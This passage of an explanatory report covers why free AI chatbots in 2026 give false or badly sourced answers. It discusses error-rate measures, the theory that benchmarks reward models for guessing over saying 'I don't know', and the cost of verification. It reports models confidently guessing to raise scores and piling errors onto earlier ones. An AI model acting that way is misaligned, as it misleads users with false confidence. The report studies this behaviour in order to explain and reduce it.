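# False and badly sourced answers in free AI chatbots: causes, error rates and effects on users

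## What a free chatbot is and the two ways its answers go wrong

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary sentences. The best known is ChatGPT, run by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI work in much the same way. All five have a free basic version. Most of what these programs write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts are as fluent and well organized as the rest.

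### How a chatbot makes an answer

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that a company has fitted to an enormous amount of text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "The footbridge in this small town opened in", the probability is spread over dozens of years, but the software still picks one. This process doesn't look anything up and uses only what the model's numbers retain from training, which is much less for a fact mentioned once on a single page than for one repeated on thousands of pages.

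Many models can also write intermediate text before they answer, in which they break the question into parts, try a solution and review it. Reasoning effort is the amount of this text a model writes. The model predicts its reasoning token by token, just as it predicts its answer, so OpenAI's training site for users draws a bit too neat a contrast when it describes reasoning as working through problems "logically, rather than just giving the most likely answer". The extra text helps because each step becomes part of the passage the model continues from, so a contradiction in the text can change what follows, but it adds no facts from outside.

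When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a search query, and the chatbot's software runs it and adds text from some of the pages found to the passage the model is working from. This text then shapes the model's prediction, usually strongly. The answer can now include things the model never learned in training, such as today's weather or last week's election result, but it can also repeat any mistakes on those pages.

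Verification here means any step that checks a claim before the chatbot states it, such as searching, reading a source or re-examining a draft. Reasoning and searching can both check a claim, but they don't always do so. For example, a model can search and accept the first sentence that fits without looking further.

### Hallucination and source error

Suppose a footbridge in the imaginary town of Harwick Fell opened in 1926. Someone asks a chatbot when it opened, and the chatbot answers 1911 without running a search. No page gives that date, but it is a believable year for such a bridge. This is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that the model produces itself rather than taking from a source.

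Suppose the chatbot does search. It finds the website of a local hotel, which wrongly dates the footbridge to 1911 because the owner confused it with the railway station. The chatbot repeats the date and adds a link. This is a source error, a false statement that the chatbot repeats from a web page it retrieved.

The two answers are identical, but almost nothing that prevents one prevents the other. A search would probably have prevented the hallucination, since the town council's page has the right year. So would abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing. A second look at the draft might also have been enough. None of this works for the answer taken from the hotel's page, because the chatbot has already searched and found an answer, and its draft matches its source. A better choice of pages would help, or a second page whose author did not copy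 from the hotel. A user who looks for the source of the hallucinated date finds nothing, but one who follows the link to the hotel's page finds the date there and becomes more convinced of it.

A false answer with a link can be either kind of error. If the chatbot opens the council's page, which gives 1926, but writes 1911 and links to the page, that is a hallucination, because the page does not give that date. A popular myth that the model absorbed in training is harder to classify. It counts here as a hallucination if the chatbot retrieved no page repeating it for this answer, even if many web pages do. Some researchers call any false answer a hallucination, whatever its origin, so a published "hallucination rate" may include both kinds of error.

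How sure an answer sounds is separate from whether it is right. Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and the chance of being right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A poorly calibrated chatbot gives the date of the footbridge as confidently as it names the capital of France. Whether this does harm depends on the reader. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer when checking it, or using one's own judgment, would have done better. For example, a resident of Harwick Fell who has walked past the 1926 plaque for years might decide from the chatbot's answer that the plaque must be wrong.

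### What free users get

The free tier of a chatbot is the model, settings and limits that a user gets without paying. Companies sell models in families of several sizes, and a small model is one of the cheaper, faster ones in its family. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Luna is the smallest, according to Bonifacic's guide to the free plan, *ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's small model is Haiku. 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) reported that a new version, Claude Haiku 5.5, came out a few hours before GPT-6 reached ChatGPT, and took the two releases as signs of a price war over small models.

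Free users of ChatGPT have had Luna since August 2026. In OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated August 6, the company made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free accounts and for Go, its cheapest paid plan, while subscribers to the dearer Plus and Pro plans got Sol. The following week it was to lift the limit on text chats for Free and Go users, though limits stayed on file uploads and images. GPT-6 came in October. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol from October 7, and Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna from October 8, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese business report. (Go users pay, but for this purpose they sit with the free ones.)

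OpenAI's help pages are unreliable on this last change. The *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, which has no fixed date, names GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the interactive charts and buttons that arrived with GPT-6, but it also says that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming the default model for Free and Go users", a line probably left over from August. Later entries in the *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) add a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to Work and Codex, the company's tools for office tasks and programming, but not to ordinary chat.

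Free ChatGPT users can request more reasoning by pressing a button labeled Think or choosing "Think harder" in the phone app's menu. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the default, OpenAI used the same model for Think, so the button gave the model more time to reason but didn't switch to a larger one. Free users have to request the extra reasoning when they want it, while Plus and Pro subscribers have a slider that sets how much the model thinks. ChatGPT's free tier also includes web search, so the complaint that free chatbots can't look things up is false for ChatGPT. How often free chatbots search depends partly on cost.

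GPT-6 can also now begin its answer while it is still thinking or searching, and add what it finds later. OpenAI says that on questions that need a web search, the first words appear 44 percent sooner on average than with GPT-5.6, 华尔街见闻 reports. The user may therefore see the opening sentences before the model has the search results. This doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since the model can correct itself further down, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph will miss the correction.

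Spoken conversations run on separate models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), on September 9 the company moved Go subscribers from its voice model GPT-Live-1 to the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, with up to three hours of use a day, and left Plus subscribers on the full version. The entry names no voice model for free accounts, which presumably get nothing better than Go subscribers do. The voice model can pass a search or a hard question to one of the text models, and the user's plan determines which ones are available, so the same question may get a different answer when spoken than when typed.

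### Free has not always meant small

ChatGPT has given free users a small model and most paying users a larger one for only a few months. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, both free and paying users got it, and free users moved to a smaller version once they reached the cap. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026) describes the same arrangement for February 2026, and Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026) gives similar caps for March. Both are third-party guides, so their exact numbers may be unreliable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that OpenAI again gave everyone the same new default model in May.

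| 2026 | Free default in ChatGPT | Standard model for Plus | Terms for free users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | 10 messages per 5 hours, then GPT-5.2 Mini | FreeAcademy |
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 10 messages per 5 hours; one message a day to GPT-5.4 Thinking | Zenken |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | New personalization features for paying users first | MacRumors |
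| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unlimited text chats; Think button | OpenAI |
| October 8 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | Answers can begin before the thinking ends | 华尔街见闻 |

In the spring, free users could use a good model only in small amounts. Since August, they have had unlimited use of a smaller model. This change is not simply a decline, because a small model can outperform the previous generation's standard model, as OpenAI reports Luna does on factual accuracy.

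The same model could still come with different settings on free and paid plans. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists a context window of 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus and 128,000 for Pro. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, including the conversation so far and any web pages. A long conversation and a few long articles will fill 16,000 tokens, which is roughly 12,000 English words.

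Duck.ai, a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo, lets people choose among models from several developers. In a list from the spring of 2026, DuckDuckGo offered free users mostly small models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, and kept the larger ones for subscribers. Subscribers on the top plan also got more reasoning effort. Free and paid versions of ChatGPT now often differ in both model and effort too, which makes comparisons harder. If a free chatbot makes more mistakes than its paid version, the cause may be the size of the model, the amount of reasoning, the number of pages it read, or some mixture of these.

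The date of a test also matters, because ChatGPT's free default changed at least four times between February and October 2026, and research on chatbots seldom appears within two months of the test. A study of "free ChatGPT" from spring 2026 tested a model that paying users also had and that nobody now gets by default. If the testers sent more than ten questions in a sitting from one free account, some of the answers may have come from the smaller fallback model without anyone recording it.

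### Two ways to count errors

People often confuse two kinds of error rate. The claim error rate is the share of factual claims that are false. The response error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

If a chatbot makes ten factual claims per answer, and every second answer contains one false claim, then a hundred answers contain a thousand claims, fifty of them false. An advertiser would cite the claim error rate of 5 percent, while a critic would cite the response error rate of 50 percent for the same answers.

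The claim error rate and the response error rate can't be calculated from each other, because false claims can cluster in a few answers. If the fifty false claims were all in ten answers, five in each, the claim error rate would still be 5 percent, but the response error rate would drop to 10 percent. If each claim instead had an independent 5 percent chance of being false, about 40 percent of ten-claim answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

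The response error rate also depends on answer length. 华尔街见闻, citing OpenAI's safety report, reported that GPT-6 Luna's answers to a set of medical questions averaged 5,289 characters, against 2,920 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the number of claims grew in proportion, from ten to eighteen, and each claim still had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the response error rate would rise from 40 percent to about 60 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Real answers will not follow this formula closely, since some of the added length is explanation or repetition, but it is hard to compare chatbots that write at different lengths by response error rate alone.

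At least one news report on Luna has already confused the two rates. In August OpenAI said that, on its internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were about 62 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* repeated this correctly. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* changed it to "62% fewer factual errors", which describes the number of errors rather than the number of responses containing them. In the example above, a 62 percent cut would reduce the flawed answers from fifty in a hundred to nineteen, but those nineteen could contain nineteen false claims or all of the original fifty.

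## Theory: why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

Chatbots often make up an answer instead of saying they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

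The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a company fits the model to text, and this statistical process leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The company then trains the model further to be helpful and accurate. This second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing more.

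### How true text leads to false statements

The goal of pretraining is to match how probable each piece of text is in the language as a whole, including text the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well must make errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones, even if it was trained only on true statements. A model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from its training text, but it would not meet the goal of pretraining.

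The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a test made up half of true statements from the training distribution and half of plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort these without any further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model sorts wrongly in this way. The bound is then:

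error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid and |E| is the number that are errors, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. For the statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, it is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if it were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would fit the text better, and training makes such easy improvements.

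The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Any falsehood that the model misclassifies as valid has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test, so its share of the output is at least twice its share of the test. The opposite mistake is to give a true statement a probability below the 1/|E| threshold. If δ is small, the share of the model's output below the threshold is about the same as the share of the training text below it. Few of the statements below the threshold are true, and each of those has a tiny probability, so most of that output must be false.

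The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with a birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, ignoring "I don't know" for simplicity. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is just below that, the model classifies every date as an error. This is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ equal to zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent.

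### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a more concrete estimate for facts with no pattern behind them, like birthdays. They use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

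The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample turned up only once, then about a fifth of the next birthdays to come up will belong to people whom the sample missed. The model can't have learned those, and a model that imitates confident text will mostly supply a date anyway. The full bound subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate (N is the number of training examples):

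error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a million examples, the correction that depends on N is about 12 percentage points, which is large compared with a singleton rate of 20 percent. With a billion examples, it is half a point. The term 2/|E| is also half a point for birthdays, so the floor would be about 19 percent if δ were zero. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so better statistics could not lower the floor by much.

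This explains why chatbots almost never get a country's capital wrong but do invent dates for obscure people. It would also explain the invented year for the footbridge in Harwick Fell, if only the town council's page gives the real one. But the theorem covers an idealized case in which there is one way to write each fact, no fact gives a clue to another, and users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. People may well ask about their own town or doctor more often than the web mentions them, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the proportions differ.

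In the theory, models make errors not only on rare facts but also on tasks they are badly suited to. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives the word as tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. More reasoning can fix this kind of error because the question contains the answer. If the model never stored a fact, such as a person's birthday, more reasoning can't recover it, though it may help the model recognize that it is guessing.

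Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the 2025 paper's statistical argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which showed that calibrated models must hallucinate on arbitrary facts, whatever their architecture and however clean their data. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that this version counted a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version instead divides plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and counts "I don't know" as valid.

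The bound applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. This work therefore doesn't prove that chatbots will always hallucinate, though people often cite it as proof. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would have a large δ, and so could a chatbot after further training. The remaining question is why chatbots don't abstain more after that training.

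### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. As a result, a model that always guesses will wrongly rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

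Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rate "I don't know" below a decent answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can unintentionally build products that tend to guess.

The remedy they propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which answering should pay. For a model with probability p of being right, the average score from answering is:

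p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper gives 2 here, an error that the later journal version corrects. If a model is 60 percent confident, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With t = 0, there is no penalty and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

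### Two small models, scored again

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and gave no answer to 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and gave no answer to 52 percent. The table applies the penalty rule to these figures.

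| Points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (t = 0) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) | −212 | −651 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, although it is wrong almost three times as often. The newer model scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one. But fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, so if a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been.

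A later test shows that instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both models on SimpleQA again for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version published in *Nature*. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2 percent. They then added a line to each question telling the model that only right answers would count, so it should make its best guess. Its abstentions fell to 1.5 percent. Its right answers rose to 21.8 percent, narrowly ahead of o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7 percent.

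The same small model was wrong on a fifth of the questions or on three quarters of them, depending on one added instruction. It had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it guessed instead, it gave about six more right answers and fifty-six more wrong ones per hundred questions, so only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

### Telling the model how it will be marked

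Kalai and colleagues call a question with its marking scheme attached an "open rubric". The journal version mostly states the rule as a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns t. This leads to the same decisions as the penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model that is 60 percent confident in its answer should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6.

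They tested whether open rubrics would make a known remedy for hallucination look worth adopting. The remedy has the model answer a question twice, independently, and then compare the two answers. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. This form of verification takes three runs of the model instead of one. The test used four large models from the leading American developers: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

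| SimpleQA score, without → with the remedy | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking not stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Marking not stated, penalty 1 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Marking stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Marking stated, penalty 1 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

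The remedy lowers every model's score in the first row, which corresponds to an ordinary leaderboard, so a developer who cares about rank would leave it out. When the marking is stated, the remedy helps all four models with or without a penalty. In the no-penalty case, however, the experimenters changed the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Stating the penalty also helped without the remedy. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 because it held back more of its doubtful answers, though still not enough of them. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. Current models become more cautious when told the penalty, but they remain overconfident.

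### What this means for small models

A small model has fewer adjustable numbers for storing facts, so it loses many that a larger model trained on the same text retains. The singleton rate sets a minimum error rate for base models of any size, and a small model's error rate is likely to be further above it. In the theory, the best sorter of true and false statements in a family of small models is worse than the best in a family of large ones, which raises the lower bound on the small models' error rate.

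But a model can lack knowledge without claiming to have it. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. According to OpenAI, making such estimates well, which is called calibration, takes much less computation than answering accurately.

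The SimpleQA results fit this. In OpenAI's figures, the two small models had almost the same share of right answers, but one was wrong almost three times as often as the other. The journal version also allows a comparison between model sizes. GPT-5's scores imply that it got 49 percent of the questions right and about 44 percent wrong, and abstained on about 7 percent. The smaller GPT-5-mini, tested by the same procedure, got 16 percent right but 21 percent wrong, about half GPT-5's share of wrong answers.

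At least in this pair, then, size is a better predictor of ignorance than of false confidence. Users of the small model still have reason for caution, because 57 percent of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, compared with about 47 percent for GPT-5. Both models would do much better on everyday questions than on SimpleQA, which is full of obscure ones, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Establishing a general rule about size would take benchmarks that cover many models of different sizes.

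The theory suggests that the developer of a free chatbot can limit the harm from gaps in a small model's knowledge by training it to say "I don't know." How often it does so is as much a product decision as a technical one.

### Objections to the theory

One complaint is that the theory ignores how language models work internally. Kalai and colleagues consider this a strength, because the bound then holds for any system that fits a probability distribution to text. But it leaves some errors unexplained, such as the invented book and article references for which chatbots are notorious. A real reference usually appears in many places, such as the author's website, the journal and other papers' bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low and the errors few. The journal version attributes these errors to the way neural networks store titles, which is less reliable than a database. That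 is plausible, but it means the singleton rate explains only some hallucinations.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, dispute the idea that hallucination is mainly a lack of knowledge. They asked ten small base models about the 2020 and 2022 occurrences of 100 recurring events and collected 150 answers per question from each model. A model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. They conclude that in these cases the model had the fact but sometimes failed to retrieve it.

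Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that picks at random among ten likely winners of a contest will also give the right answer about 15 times in 150. They also kept only questions that a model answered correctly several times, so the data can't show how often retrieval fails. Still, Ricco and colleagues found that a model's right answers agree with each other more than its wrong ones do. If that holds, asking a question twice and comparing the answers should catch some errors of either kind.

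Another objection is that users dislike a chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know". WildBench, which uses real conversations, gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Its designers apparently thought a flawed answer more useful than none, though this is their judgment and not a measurement of what users want. OpenAI's published rules for its models, by contrast, rank a wrong answer below no answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A made-up expansion of an acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They concede that people rarely state the stakes in their questions, so a chatbot would have to infer them. Neither version of the paper includes a test of how users react to more abstention,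 and this is probably the largest gap between the theory and a commercial product.

It is also uncertain whether new scoring rules would change the products. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* experiment shows that open rubrics would make one remedy score better, but nobody trained a model under the new rules to see whether it hallucinated less. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary on the paper, *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, objects that the idea isn't new and that three years of work since ChatGPT's release had reduced the failures only moderately. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties for wrong answers are old. Their new proposal is to state the penalty in the question and apply it to the main benchmarks instead of to special tests for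 hallucination.

The results for the two small models suggest that benchmarks matter less than the theory implies. OpenAI cut the error rate from 75 percent in o4-mini to 26 percent in gpt-5-thinking-mini, and accepted slightly lower accuracy, while the leading benchmarks still rewarded guessing. A company can evidently make its models more cautious without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the industry's shared tests is convenient for a developer.

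The theory still applies to chatbots that search the web, though less strongly, because grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. The theory does not cover sourcing errors.

### When one false claim leads to another

The theory's error rate is the share of answers that contain any false claim, so an answer with one false claim counts the same as an answer with five. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that false claims become more common toward the end of long answers, and that this relative rise is steeper in larger models.

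Chakrabarti tested eleven models from three families whose weights are public, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models wrote long answers from memory, with reasoning turned off. In most of the tests, a Claude model split each answer into claims and searched the web for support for each one. The table gives the results for biographies written by Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

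| Parameters | Unsupported claims overall | At the start of an answer | Rise by the end, in points | Rise relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 91% | 90% | 3 | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 87% | 83% | 7 | 9% |
| 4 billion | 72% | 57% | 24 | 43% |
| 8 billion | 53% | 41% | 18 | 44% |
| 14 billion | 33% | 22% | 15 | 70% |
| 32 billion | 35% | 20% | 22 | 110% |

The larger models made far fewer unsupported claims overall, so the title's phrase "reliability scales inversely", which is based on the last column, is a misleading summary of the whole table. A model that starts at 90 percent has almost no room to get worse, and from 4 billion parameters upward the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend. The relative rise keeps growing mainly because the starting rate keeps falling. The table does show that even the better models in this family become noticeably less reliable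 as an answer goes on.

Part of the reason may be that each claim becomes text for the model to continue from. If a biography gives someone the wrong university, the model may go on to describe teachers and classmates there. To test this, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with those that followed a supported one, using only answers that contained both kinds so that topics too hard for the model would not distort the result. In the 0.6-billion model, 80 percent of claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, against 74 percent after a supported one. In the 8-billion model, the figures were 50 and 29 percent. The larger model had lower rates in both cases, but the ratio between them rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

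This comparison can't rule out that some parts of a topic are harder than others, so that errors cluster without causing each other. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while the models were writing. After the first unsupported claim, a larger model from the same family ran alongside, and the intervention lowered the probability of words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, while holding their average disagreement constant. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. This is better evidence that early errors help to cause later ones, but the method isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the larger model at every step could use it to write the answer instead.

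False claims that follow an earlier one may also be harder to detect. One common detection method samples several versions of a statement and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning signal was about 30 percent weaker when an unsupported claim directly followed another than when it was the first in a run. Once the wrong university is in the text, the model can continue from it with little sign of uncertainty.

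The study's findings may not carry over to free chatbots. It covers English answers written from memory by models of up to 32 billion parameters, without the search and optional reasoning that ChatGPT's free tier offers. No human checked a sample of Claude's labels. If the pattern does carry over, the extra claims in a long answer from a free chatbot are more likely to be false than the ones at the top, and readers who judge the answer by its opening paragraph will underestimate its errors.

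## What verification costs and when a chatbot searches

A checked answer costs more than one from memory, according to OpenAI's price lists. This fits the popular explanation that free chatbots make mistakes because checking costs money and cheap models skip it. But the price difference doesn't show that small models check too little, or that OpenAI wanted them to.

### What each check costs

OpenAI charges outside developers by the token to use its models. Input, the text a model reads, is cheaper than output, the text it writes. At the September launch, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

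Suppose someone asks Luna when the footbridge in Harwick Fell opened, and Luna answers from memory in 400 tokens. At $0.50 per million tokens written, the answer costs $0.0002, ignoring the few tokens in the question. If Luna instead reads 15,000 tokens of web pages and writes 1,000 tokens, including a search query and a fuller answer, the reading costs $0.0015 and the writing $0.0005. The total is $0.002, ten times the cost of the answer from memory.

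A developer also pays for the search itself. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, for all its current models. With one search, Luna's checked answer costs $0.012, which is sixty times as much as its answer from memory, and most of that $0.012 is the fee. Sol's answer from memory costs $0.004. Its checked answer costs $0.04 without the fee and $0.05 with it, which is 12.5 times as much as the answer from memory. The fee therefore matters far more to a developer who uses Luna, the small model.

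Searching is only one way to check an answer. The table shows how much several checks would add to the $0.0002 cost of Luna's answer. The token counts are examples, and reasoning tokens count as output.

| Check | Example | Added cost | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Luna writes 3,000 more tokens | $0.0015 | Luna writes them one after another before it answers |
| Web search | One search | $0.01 | The search service has to respond |
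| Reading pages | Luna reads 15,000 tokens | $0.0015 | The software fetches the pages and Luna processes them |
| A stronger model | Sol answers from memory in 400 tokens | $0.004 | A second model has to read the question and reply |

One search costs as much as 20,000 tokens of reasoning from Luna, but only 1,000 from Sol. A developer trying to save money with Luna therefore has a reason to have it reason at length and search rarely. Longer reasoning works for arithmetic, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored, such as the footbridge's opening year. Using Sol also costs less than searching, but Sol may not have stored the year either.

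A search can cost more than in this example. In *Heads up*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer warned that one request can trigger several searches, which developers pay for but don't see. Another poster had found single web pages of 40,000 tokens, which would each cost $0.004 to read with Luna and $0.08 with Sol. For two older small models, OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 tokens of page text per search. At that rate, the 15,000 tokens in the example would take about two searches, and Luna's checked answer would cost $0.022.

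### List prices are not the company's costs

Outside developers pay these prices. OpenAI's own cost for a ChatGPT answer is not public, and prices and costs can differ a great deal. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of the previous small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to a table in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, another thread on the forum. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that more efficient new code had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. That saving alone doesn't explain the price cut, though other savings may have contributed.

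Competition probably explains part of the price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Luna's old price may therefore have been far above its cost, or its new price may be close to cost or below it.

The search fee is just as uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list price when ChatGPT searches and hasn't said what a search costs it. If a search costs OpenAI a tenth of a cent, Luna's checked answer costs about fifteen times as much as its answer from memory, rather than sixty.

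If a billion free ChatGPT users each asked ten questions a week, answering all of them from memory with GPT-6 Luna would cost $2 million a week at list prices. Searching once for every answer would raise the cost to $120 million a week. Even if the real figures are much lower, a company with that many free users has an obvious reason to care how often its chatbot searches.

### Do falling prices remove the motive?

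Cheaper tokens should make checking more affordable. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* argued that lower prices can make it economical to analyze documents on a large scale, and the same should be true of reading web pages for an answer. The next table repeats the footbridge example for three sets of token prices, each including one search that costs one cent.

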